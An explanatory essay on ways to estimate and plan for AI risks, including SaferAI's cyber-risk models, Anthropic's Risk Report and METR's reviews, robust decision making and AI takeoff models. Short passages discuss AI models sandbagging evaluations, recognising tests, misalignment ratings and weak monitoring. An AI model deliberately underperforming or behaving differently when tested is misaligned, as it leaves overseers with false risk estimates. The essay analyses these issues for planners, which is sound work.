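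The analysts begin choosing scenarios by listing possible actors, targets and types of attack. Actors range from amateur hackers to the most capable state agencies. SaferAI kept nine of the 560 combinations, favouring attacks that were common, realistic, different from one another and likely to benefit from AI. The nine include phishing by amateurs, ransomware, sabotage of infrastructure and state espionage. Because SaferAI selected for a likely benefit from AI, the nine are not a fair sample of cybercrime, and the number in which AI helps attackers is weak evidence of how widely it helps them.

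Next, the analysts break each scenario into four factors: the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. They divide the probability of success by tactic, using up to 14 tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what intruders do. An attack succeeds only if every tactic in the model succeeds. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match with tests of AI, but each split can leave out a route that an expert would have allowed for in a broader judgement.

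The third step is to estimate a baseline, the risk if attackers had no useful AI. SaferAI based its estimate on crime statistics, case studies and security companies' reports, many of them two or three years old, and had specialists review it. To test this review process, SaferAI gave one reviewer 12 probabilities, having falsified three of them and the reasoning behind those three. The reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that a specialist will notice a gross error, but the test involved only one person and doesn't show that the other nine figures were right.

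The analysts then choose indicators of what AI can do. SaferAI considered about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and used two. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions and lists how long the fastest human team took on each. BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities that an AI system must find, exploit or repair.

In the fifth step, experts estimate uplift, the change in each factor when attackers use AI. For every factor, they consider about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they assume that it is the hardest one an AI system can reliably solve and that attackers have full access to the system. They then give their best guess for the factor, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. Analysts can then use a new AI system's test scores to look up its estimated risk without asking the experts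 again.

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They studied one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which required 50 sets of estimates from each person. The experts first made their estimates alone, then discussed them in an online workshop led by superforecasters and revised them. Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have taken too long, so SaferAI used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five fictional cybersecurity experts.

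Finally, the analysts combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for every factor from the ranges the experts gave, calculates the annual damage, and repeats the process many times. The results show the average annual damage and the chance that the annual damage exceeds any given amount.

### A small example

Suppose 20 criminal groups each make five attempts a year to steal data from companies. An attempt has three steps, which succeed with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, each given that the previous step worked. The whole attempt therefore succeeds with a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 2%. With 100 attempts a year, the groups can expect two successes. If each success costs the victim $10 million, the expected damage is $20 million a year.

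| Case | Groups | Probability of last step | Expected successes a year | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 0.1 | 2 | $20m |
| AI improves the last step | 20 | 0.3 | 6 | $60m |
| AI attracts more groups | 60 | 0.1 | 6 | $60m |
| Both | 60 | 0.3 | 18 | $180m |

AI help with the last step, the bottleneck, could raise the expected damage tenfold. Even perfect help with the first step could only double it, because that step's probability is already 0.5. A test of whether AI can perform the last step is therefore more useful to a planner than a test of the first. Halving the probability of any step halves the expected damage, so defenders have no reason to prefer one step over another.

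The choice of measure also affects how large AI's effect appears. If attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in a year rises from 87% without AI to 99.8% when AI improves the last step. That increase looks small, even though the damage has tripled.

Monte Carlo simulation is useful when the inputs are uncertain. For example, one expert might think AI will change nothing, while another thinks it will double the number of groups and raise the probability of the last step succeeding to 0.3. Their estimates of annual damage are $20 million and $120 million, which average $70 million. If the simulation mixed one expert's figure for groups with the other's figure for the last step, it would also produce results of $40 million and $60 million. The average would fall to $60 million, and the chance of the worst result would drop from 50% to 25%. SaferAI avoids this by drawing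 all the values in each run from the same expert.

The example also assumes every success costs the same. Suppose one success in a hundred costs $2 billion, perhaps because the stolen data lets the thieves into a bank. The average cost per success is then about $30 million, and the expected damage without AI is about $60 million, the same total as in the table's second row, where AI improves the last step. With two successes a year, there is a 90% chance that five years of records would contain no such event. An analyst using those records would probably set the average cost per success far too low. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method likely underestimates risks of this kind, and recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

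### What SaferAI found about cyberattacks

The cyber study compared the baseline with the best AI systems of October 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. AI raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The expected damage rose again, significantly, with a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. The estimates suggested that AI would draw more criminals into ransomware attacks on small companies but add few to the groups that attack large ones.

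Existing AI raised the estimated risk most for phishing by amateurs, because AI can research victims and write personal messages. That is plausible, but neither benchmark measures the ability to deceive people. The estimators had to infer this ability from an AI system's skill at hacking, so the result depends more on their general view of AI than on the test scores.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The explanation Claude generated was that AI tools could mislead and hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also suspect a statistical cause. For example, a baseline might give a 90% chance that an attack costs $10 million and a 10% chance that it costs $110 million, for an average of $20 million. If an estimator keeps $10 million as the most likely cost but omits the expensive cases, the average halves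 even though the attack hasn't changed. The espionage result is especially doubtful because Anthropic had reported in November 2025 that it disrupted an AI-orchestrated espionage campaign.

In the ransomware scenario for small companies, Claude's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the estimates are multiplied together. If the number of actors, the number of attempts and the damage per attack were each 70% lower, the total would be about 1/37 as large. In the actual results, the experts' estimate of the increase in risk was in places more than ten times Claude's.

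The human estimates aren't a reliable standard either. Some of the nine experts gave wider ranges where their best guesses were further from the group's average, as one would hope from people who know their colleagues disagree. For others, there was almost no such relationship. The average of their combined estimates was also above the middle half of the results, so a minority of very high estimates largely determined it. The most worried experts would therefore heavily influence a budget based on the average but have little effect on one based on the median.

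Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, which they consider better suited to setting priorities. The study also assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to AI, and it leaves out any new defences. It can therefore help the official estimate future losses, but not the share of them that the cyber programme would prevent, which mattered more in the official's table. The official could extend the model by asking experts how much the programme would lower the probability of each step.

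The official would also need a forecast of AI progress. SaferAI's network can accept a range of AI abilities, each with its own probability, but someone has to supply those probabilities, and critics of the approach doubt that anyone can.

### Coarser scales

Some uses require more precise estimates than others. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Regulators can enforce this limit because engineers can estimate failure rates for a known design. With a similar limit for AI, two sets of estimates that differ tenfold could fall on opposite sides of it.

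Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), who adapted probabilistic risk assessment from other industries to AI, ask for less precision. According to Murray and colleagues, Wisakanto's team begins with an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting, identifies the hazards, and then traces the paths to harm. They estimate the likelihood of a harmful scenario by multiplying three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if someone does. They place the result in a band that spans orders of magnitude and combine it with a severity level, from marginal to globally catastrophic, in a ten-level risk matrix.

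A band from 1% to 10%, for instance, would contain both the 2% and the 6% chance of success in the small example, so an analyst using it would miss a threefold increase in damage. But a threefold difference is well within the disagreement between SaferAI's estimators. Wide bands more accurately reflect what experts know, while separate steps are more useful for finding where a defence would help. Murray and colleagues mainly object that the alternative can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

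The UK government takes a similar approach to national emergencies. Its National Security Risk Assessment is internal, and the National Risk Register is the public version. Touzet and colleagues describe the register's method as semi-quantitative, because officials assign scores to broad categories of likelihood and impact and plot the scores on a matrix. They can then compare a pandemic with a cyberattack without converting deaths and power cuts into dollars.

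For each risk, officials assess a reasonable worst-case scenario, a severe version of the event that they still consider plausible. In the small example, that might be the $2 billion theft, which has about a 2% chance each year. The entry would help emergency planners decide how much capacity they need, but it would omit the ordinary thefts, which cost $20 million a year. Adding up the entries therefore wouldn't give the expected losses from cybercrime.

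The assessment's timescale also poorly matches the cyber programme's, because the assessment has looked only two years ahead for malicious attacks and the programme runs for five. The government has treated AI mainly as a chronic risk, a continuing pressure that can make many emergencies more likely or more damaging. It handles such risks separately from sudden events, which avoids forcing AI into one square of a matrix. But if AI makes cyberattacks more common, the effect appears only as a higher score for cyberattacks, with no separate baseline to show how much of the change is due to AI.

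### Sparse data, linked steps and diffuse harms

Critics of these methods point out that there are few recorded AI harms to check the estimates against. SaferAI's pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), acknowledges this but notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also relies on expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because nuclear experts can draw on decades of operating records for equipment that changes slowly, while SaferAI's experts had to imagine attacks with AI systems that did not yet exist.

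Murray and colleagues reply, more convincingly, that a numerical prediction can turn out to be wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and crime statistics show no change, its builders must revise it, whereas someone who predicted a "significant" rise could avoid admitting the mistake. Murray and colleagues propose registering some predictions before controlled trials of AI assistance and checking others against security companies' data. One of their models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out noticeably more attacks that both steal and encrypt a victim's data.

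Such checks are difficult because AI and crime are changing at the same time. Losses reported to the FBI roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, but the totals don't show how much AI contributed. Controlled trials avoid this problem but cannot cover every scenario, since researchers cannot ask a foreign intelligence agency to attack real targets with and without AI.

Another objection is that success at one step may make success at the next more likely, and multiplying probabilities gives the wrong answer if the estimates ignore this. SaferAI therefore asks experts to estimate each step assuming the previous one succeeded, but it does not model every dependence. For example, if AI makes attacks more successful, more criminals will probably attempt them, which would move the figure in the small example from $60 million to closer to $180 million. Analysts could add a shared cause to the network,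 but Murray and colleagues say they left out such refinements to keep the first version simple.

The tests themselves create a more serious link between estimates. An AI system may score below its true ability because the testers failed to elicit its full performance, or because it deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). Every estimate that depends on the score would then be too low, and averaging in more experts' estimates or adding more scenarios would not correct the error. Murray and colleagues expect that the chance of such a failure, if included in the model, would influence the result more than any other parameter.

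The method also suits some harms better than others. Murray and colleagues designed it for cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and do not claim that it works for bias or labour market disruption. In GO-Science's Transformation Economy scenario, half of the displaced workers never find new jobs, but there is no attacker, no single event and no chain of steps that a defender could break. Loss of control has a chain of steps but no baseline, because it cannot happen without AI. The method also does not cover threats that nobody has listed.

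A government that used these models alone would have detailed figures for ransomware and none for unemployment, and could spend more on the risk that is easier to count. Touzet and colleagues caution against relying on probabilities alone for the worst outcomes. They studied nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with guarantees that certain failures cannot happen under specified conditions. AI developers can't yet offer such guarantees because they don't understand the internal workings of their systems well enough.

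### A company's own risk report

AI companies have mostly relied on capability thresholds, which commit them to add safeguards when a system shows a dangerous ability in tests. Murray and colleagues object that these thresholds measure a source of risk but not the risk itself, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) goes further by rating the risk of catastrophic harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" in February to "low".

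Anthropic supports that rating with eight claims, many of which express likelihoods in words. Together they resemble a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting) more than SaferAI's chain of events. One claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour in general without the company knowing. Anthropic bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. It considers that each of these four kinds of evidence alone makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

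Several moderate pieces of evidence can justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, and two tests would each miss the problem 30% of the time but never raise a false alarm. If the model passes both and the tests fail independently, the chance of misalignment falls to about 2%. If the second test always misses what the first misses, it falls only to about 7%. One possible shared cause of failure, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

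METR, which evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, giving less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

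The reviewers thus accepted the rating but little of the argument for it. Planners need to know both, since a risk kept low by safeguards may stay low as AI improves, while one that is low because models are not yet capable enough will rise as they become more capable, unless something else changes. The review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and the company had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

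METR had more access, including extensive non-public data, when it reviewed the section on automated AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that the equivalent section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These two findings are compatible because such a threshold is meant to give warning before the risk becomes high.

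A company's estimate also depends on whether its safeguards are running. Anthropic uses automated filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web, these filters were not running for 133 million chats with contractors over 11 months, until April 2026. SaferAI's cyber models leave out safeguards, on the grounds that determined attackers can currently get past most of them. An analyst who included them would have to estimate how often a filter fails when someone tries to evade it and how often it isn't running.

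## How does robust decision making test a plan without a forecast?

SaferAI's method for estimating the damage from AI-assisted crime requires a probability for each level of AI ability. Robust decision making (RDM) doesn't need those probabilities because it starts from a proposed plan. Analysts run the plan through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and revise it. They still have to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, but not how likely each one is.

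Robust decision making (RDM) begins with a plan rather than the forecast used in predict-then-act analysis. Analysts then ask what someone would have to believe about the future to reject that plan in favour of another. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) calls this running the analysis "backward".

### From a plan to its weak points

Analysts begin an RDM study by working with the people who will make the decision, and those it affects, to list uncertainties, options, relationships and measures of success. The uncertainties are factors that planners can't control. The options are the actions they can take. The relationships are rules, usually written into a computer model, for calculating a result from an option and a set of values for the uncertainties. The measures of success are the results that people care about.

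For the cyber-defence official, the uncertainties are the losses from cybercrime in 2031 and the share of them that the programme prevents. The options are to buy the programme or not. The relationship between these is that the net benefit of buying the programme equals the losses multiplied by the share prevented, minus the $6 billion cost. The official uses this as the measure of success, and the programme fails if the net benefit is below zero.

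Next, the analysts run each option through many combinations of the uncertain values. Suppose a computer generates 10,000 futures, with losses spread evenly between $46 billion and $93 billion and the share prevented spread evenly between 5% and 15%. The programme loses money in about 40% of them. To break even, it must prevent at least 13% of losses if they total $46 billion, but only 6.5% if they total $93 billion. Algebra is enough to find that boundary when two values are uncertain, but with 20, analysts need a statistical search called scenario discovery.

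Finally, the planners compare the trade-offs between the options, revise them, and run the model again. They repeat this until they have a plan they are willing to adopt.

Lempert and colleagues describe a complete cycle of robust decision making at the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on increasing groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%, and ignored climate change. In 2007, RAND helped the agency test the plan in 200 futures that differed in, among other things, climate, the cost of imported water and the agency's ability to meet its own targets. The managers counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above their original best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures.

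Three of the six uncertain factors explained most of the failures, but only in combination: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it reaching the aquifers, and a larger than expected effect of climate on imports. RAND then tested a version of the plan that kept the same first steps but had the agency compare projected supply with demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. That version failed in only about 30 futures. The agency chose it and added more early investment in recycling and in storing water from wet years, which reduced the failures to 25. A longer list of early investments would have prevented nearly all the failures but been harder to carry out. Because RAND had no good cost data for the alternatives, it ranked them by difficulty, and the managers had to weigh the protection each one offered without knowing how much it would cost.

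According to Lempert and colleagues, even customers who doubted climate change supported the new plan. They only had to accept that a dry future was worth preparing for, not that a climate forecast was right. Lempert (2021) calls this approach "agree on decisions" in *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*. It could be useful in AI policy, where people who expect superhuman AI in 2027 must share a budget with people who expect it in 2050.

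### Three ways to choose from one table

Planners still need a rule for comparing the model's results. Suppose the UK government is considering three ways to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on essential services. It could wait, set up a standing response team that can expand, or launch a full programme now. The table gives the total loss from each plan, including its cost, in billions of pounds.

| Plan | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off | Largest loss |
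|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Response team | 4 | 7 | 20 | 20 |
| Full programme | 12 | 12 | 13 | 13 |

Let *L*(*a*, *f*) be the loss from plan *a* in future *f*. Under the minimax loss rule, planners find the largest loss for each plan and choose the plan for which it is smallest:

choose *a* to minimise [max over *f* of *L*(*a*, *f*)]

The largest losses are 60, 20 and 13, so this rule selects the full programme.

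Regret is the difference between a plan's result in a given future and the result of the best available plan in that future:

*R*(*a*, *f*) = *L*(*a*, *f*) − [min over all plans *b* of *L*(*b*, *f*)]

If progress is slow, waiting is best, with a loss of £1 billion. The full programme loses £12 billion, so its regret is £11 billion. Under the minimax regret rule, planners choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

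| Plan | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 3 | 47 | 47 |
| Response team | 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Full programme | 11 | 5 | 0 | 11 |

This rule selects the response team. The two rules disagree because minimax loss depends only on each plan's worst future. The full programme comes out £7 billion ahead in a take-off, so minimax loss selects it even though it costs £8 billion more under slow progress. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which covers models of climate and the economy, describes the equivalent rule for benefits as often too conservative. Minimax regret also guards against bad outcomes, but it counts spending £11 billion unnecessarily as a bad outcome.

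The third rule, satisficing, means looking for a result that is good enough. Planners set a threshold *T* and choose the plan that meets it in the most futures:

choose *a* to maximise the number of futures in which *L*(*a*, *f*) ≤ *T*

With a threshold of £15 billion, the full programme passes in all three futures and the other plans pass in two each, so the government should choose the full programme. With a threshold of £10 billion, the full programme never passes, while waiting and the response team pass in two futures each. Minimax regret would break the tie in favour of the team. At £7 billion, the team passes in more futures than any other plan. The threshold can therefore decide which plan is chosen, so whoever sets it should base it on something outside the table, such as the size of the government's emergency reserve.

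RDM analysts often combine these ideas by looking for the plan that keeps regret below some limit in the widest range of futures. If the limit is £7 billion, the response team meets it in every future, and the other two plans each fail to meet it in one.

Regret also has a weakness, because it depends on which plans are on the list. Suppose an adviser adds an emergency mobilisation that would lose £30 billion under slow or continued progress but only £5 billion in a take-off. Its largest regret is £29 billion, so the rule would never select it. But adding it reduces the smallest loss in a take-off from £13 billion to £5 billion, which raises the response team's largest regret to £15 billion. The full programme's largest regret stays at £11 billion, so the rule now selects the full programme instead of the response team, although neither plan has changed.

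The choice of futures matters just as much. The Department of Health and Social Care dropped both slow-progress scenarios from the UK set. If the government removed the slow-progress column from this table, the largest regrets would be 47, 7 and 5, and the full programme would become the recommended option. A ministry could therefore reverse the recommendation by excluding slow progress, without disputing any number in the table.

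Planners can also use regret when they disagree about values. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* summarises work by Iverson (2012), who applied minimax regret to a climate model while varying the weight given to economic growth and the environment. Lempert's slides describe a similar exercise for an imaginary town beside a clean lake, where development would bring jobs and pollution. Analysts found the best policies for each of three worldviews, measured how far each policy fell short by the standards of the other two, and searched for compromises. In AI policy, one group might care most about preventing catastrophe and another about keeping up with China. A plan with low regret for both might be easier to pass than either group's first choice.

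### When to allow automated vehicles

The RAND work that comes closest to an AI decision concerns self-driving cars. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves asked how safe automated vehicles should be before consumers can use them. They compared three policies, which would allow the vehicles once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver, and judged each policy by the total number of road deaths.

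*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes the simulation. Its uncertain inputs include how much people will drive, how much safer ordinary cars will become, how quickly people will adopt automated vehicles and whether owners can upgrade old ones. Users also enter how safe the first automated vehicles are and how their safety changes over time. The model then estimates annual deaths with and without the technology. Kalra and Groves say it does not predict any of these inputs.

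A rough calculation shows why timing matters. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If automated vehicles were 10% safer than human drivers and covered 10% of all miles, they would prevent about 370 deaths a year. If they were 90% safer and covered 80% of miles, they would prevent nearly 27,000. Most of the benefit therefore comes decades after the first sale, and a policy that delays widespread use by ten years could lead to hundreds of thousands more deaths.

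In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Kalra and Groves ran the model for 500 futures and gave two as examples. In one, consumers can buy vehicles in 2020 that are 10% safer than human drivers. The vehicles learn from the miles they drive and are about 90% safer by 2035. They account for 80% of miles by 2060 and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators wait until the vehicles are almost perfect, which delays sales until 2040. People then adopt them faster, and the vehicles account for 80% of miles in 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

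The results were unusually one-sided. In the short term, the 10% policy saved more lives than the stricter policies under nearly all conditions. In the long term, waiting never resulted in fewer deaths, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths. The 10% policy therefore had a long-term regret of about zero in every future the researchers tried. When one plan is at least as good as the others in every future, minimax loss, minimax regret and satisficing all support it, as would any set of probabilities.

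The stricter policies came close only if the vehicles could improve rapidly without widespread use. *The Enemy of Good* calls this implausible, arguing that the vehicles learn mainly from driving. Regulators can therefore see which belief would justify waiting, and someone who knows more about how the vehicles learn can challenge it.

Yet Kalra and Groves did not recommend the policy that did best in the model. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes their conclusion that a "middle ground" might save the most lives, because the public may tolerate fewer mistakes from machines than from people. Kalra told RAND's writers that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life. The model has no input for a backlash, although users can imitate one by entering slow adoption, and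 none of the three policies was a middle ground. A further round of RDM could have added both. Without it, the final recommendation rested on the researchers' judgement about the public rather than on the 500 futures.

Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles. RAND disclosed this and stated that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the report. Suspicious readers can test the conclusion with their own assumptions in RAND's *Enemy of Good* (2017), a public online version of the model.

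Nine years later, neither of RAND's two examples describes the United States well. Consumers could not buy a driverless car in 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles*, updated in July 2026, reports that vehicles that relieve the driver of responsibility generally operate only as specific services in select cities. The House passed a bill for a national framework in 2017, but the industry was still asking a Senate committee for one in 2026 (Farrah, *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, 2026). Companies have therefore been improving their vehicles through limited use, which falls between the study's early and late introductions.

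A regulator who adopted the winning policy could not have known when to apply it, because nobody can easily tell whether those vehicles have passed the 10% mark. Koopman (2023) told a House committee that human drivers average about one death per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive roughly 40 billion miles, over which human drivers would cause about 400 deaths, to distinguish a 10% improvement from chance. The comparison also has to be fair, and *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* points out that robotaxis are new cars driving slowly on good roads, whereas the human average includes drunk drivers, bad weather and 20-year-old cars. Kalra recognised the problem in 2017, when she asked how anyone would know that the cars had reached a given level of safety before their widespread use.

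Koopman also rejected the industry's claim that human error causes 94% of crashes. RAND's article repeats a similar figure. His objection weakens one reason to expect near-perfect vehicles, but it doesn't change the model's calculations, since users enter the vehicles' safety directly.

The vehicle model's argument for early release may not apply to other AI systems, even though they also improve with use. The model adds up deaths from ordinary driving, but a faulty update or a cyberattack could affect every car at once. A general-purpose AI system with millions of users has the same vulnerability on a larger scale. A study of when to release one would need an input for simultaneous failures, and early release might then no longer be the better choice in every future.

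### What could simulate advanced AI?

Nobody appears to have published an RDM study of advanced AI. In *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance*, Drescher (2026) wrote in June that she knew of no one doing this kind of computational modelling in the field. She proposed a shared model that could generate tens of thousands of futures for policy institutes, but warned that institutes that now make different mistakes might all make the same one if they shared a model. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance.

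Some recent work comes close to RDM. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) simulates many AI policies to help regulators set priorities, but its scenarios are narratives, such as short stories. At RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend measures to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes. Their aim resembles RDM's, but they argue for it in words rather than mathematics. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses mathematics, but models the race to AGI as a series of games and works out what the players would probably do.

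An RDM study needs a model that can run quickly with many different assumptions, and researchers have built several for AI progress. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model is one of the simplest to understand. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson used it to estimate the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. He measured the gap in effective compute, which combines computing power with the quality of algorithms. His best guess was that the second system would need 10,000 times as much as the first, and the model's median time to close the gap was three years. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets users enter other values.

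An RDM analyst would replace the best guess with a range. Closing a 10,000-fold gap in three years requires average growth of about 21-fold a year. At that rate, a 100-fold gap would take a year and a half, and a 100-million-fold gap would take six years. If the UK's response team started expanding when AI could automate 20% of tasks and needed two years, it would finish too late for any gap smaller than about 460-fold. The government could then ask experts whether the gap might be that small, which is a narrower question than when AGI will arrive. In the full model, growth can accelerate as AI automates research, which would give the team less time.

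Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also models the economy. Its three parts model how investment becomes effective compute, how compute automates tasks, and how automation produces economic output, some of which funds more AI. Users can change the compute needed for full automation, the returns to research and the cost of expanding production quickly. GATE estimates growth and investment but does not model how a hazard leads to harm, although it is called an integrated assessment model.

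Epoch AI's GATE model has limited use for planning against AI risks. It assumes a benevolent planner who invests to maximise the value of consumption over time, so it has no competing companies or countries and nobody who misuses AI. It omits the supply of data and lets displaced workers either move smoothly to other tasks or leave the labour force permanently. GO-Science's Transformation Economy scenario falls between these two outcomes, with half of displaced workers finding new jobs. Epoch AI also warns that a surprising result may come from a fault in the model's optimisation and suggests changing the inputs slightly to check. A person can do that for one run, but an analyst with 10,000 runs would need an automatic check, or might mistake a computing error for a future in which the plan fails.

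The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) describes a three-stage model that focuses on AI research. In the first stage, AI learns to do all of a project's coding. In the second, it learns to choose research directions and experiments as well as the best human researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers. The simulated results range from superintelligence within months to an acceleration that fades until more computing power arrives. Users can change the shape of the underlying trend, so an analyst could vary part of the model's structure as well as its numbers.

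The model's builders warn that only some of its values come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Its median date for fully automated coding is roughly three to five years later than in the group's previous model, and most of that shift came from changes to the modelling rather than new evidence. The outputs of the other models have moved too. Davidson's model gave 2040 for AGI when he built it, but with newer data it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034.

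None of these models could fill in the UK government's table on its own, because they produce dates, abilities and economic output but not losses from attacks. An analyst might connect the AI Futures Project's model to one of SaferAI's networks, which can turn AI abilities into losses. The analyst would first have to convert the AI Futures Project's measure of progress, the length of software tasks, into the hacking scores that SaferAI uses. The combined model would then need to include how defenders respond, which SaferAI left out, and how each plan changes the result. An analyst could build all this, but experts haven't agreed on a version of any of the parts.

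### Does RDM only move the guesswork?

In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged the organisation's combat modellers to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined because they used their models for insight, not prediction. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody trusted. Critics can raise the same objection to RDM. Analysts who refuse to guess the probability of rapid AI progress still have to guess which equations, ranges and uncertainties to use, and running the model thousands of times may make those guesses look like evidence.

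Lempert replies by distinguishing two uses of models. A consolidative model gathers everything relevant into one package that, once validated, can stand in for the real world and be used to make predictions. An exploratory model shows which consequences follow from which assumptions, without favouring any set of assumptions. For example, it might show that a plan fails whenever takeoff lasts less than two years, which is useful to planners even though the model can't predict how long takeoff will last. On this view, planning already relies on guesses, and RDM makes them explicit so that other people can examine and change them.

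Lempert and colleagues support this with the example of a dispute over terrorism insurance. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from very large attacks. In 2007, Congress had to decide whether to renew the scheme. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that it would cost taxpayers money, but both assumed that without it, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied that payment from 0% to 100% of uninsured losses, along with 16 other factors, in thousands of runs. The scheme saved taxpayers money under almost any assumption about payments except zero. Congress renewed it, and Lempert and colleagues say the analysis contributed significantly to the debate, though they are judging their own work.

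In that case the reply succeeds. The official forecasts contained a guess that few people had noticed and many found unrealistic once they saw it, and RDM showed that the conclusion depended on it. But RAND had an advantage that AI planners lack. The share of a loss that Congress compensates must fall between 0% and 100%, so RAND's range covered every possibility.

For AI, the analyst has to choose where each range stops. In the cyber example, the programme failed in about 40% of futures when the share of losses prevented ran from 5% to 15%. If the analyst extends that range down to zero, the programme fails in about 60%. Neither figure is a probability, although an official who reads "fails in 60% of futures" will probably treat it as one. The boundary between success and failure stays at $6 billion in losses prevented. RDM is therefore more reliable for finding the conditions under which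 a plan fails than for counting how often it fails.

Data can narrow the ranges. When RAND analysts compared carbon taxes with subsidies for clean technology, they used a model with 30 uncertain inputs and kept only futures that matched the economic record from 1950 to 2000. Emissions in the middle of the 21st century still differed by up to a factor of ten across the 1,611 futures that remained. Analysts could likewise require a model of AI progress to match past growth in computing power and test scores. But that record is short, and a range based on it can soon be too narrow. For example, an analyst who discards the most extreme 5% of runs might discard the future that occurs.

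Wider ranges can't correct a model with the wrong structure, and for AI the structure is in dispute. Lempert's more recent work therefore recommends model pluralism, or using several models instead of trusting one. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies this to climate policy. It calculates the regret of every policy under each plausible combination of model components, then selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret. This method favours faster cuts in emissions.

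Someone planning for AI risks could treat Davidson's model, GATE and the AI Futures Project's model in the same way, but would need to change the averaging step. The climate analysis averages over the uncertain numbers within each model structure and keeps only the structures as separate futures. With an AI model, that average would blend a takeoff of a few months with one that fizzles out, and the response team would look adequate for a middling future that neither kind of run had produced.

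## How can computation pick the few scenarios that matter?

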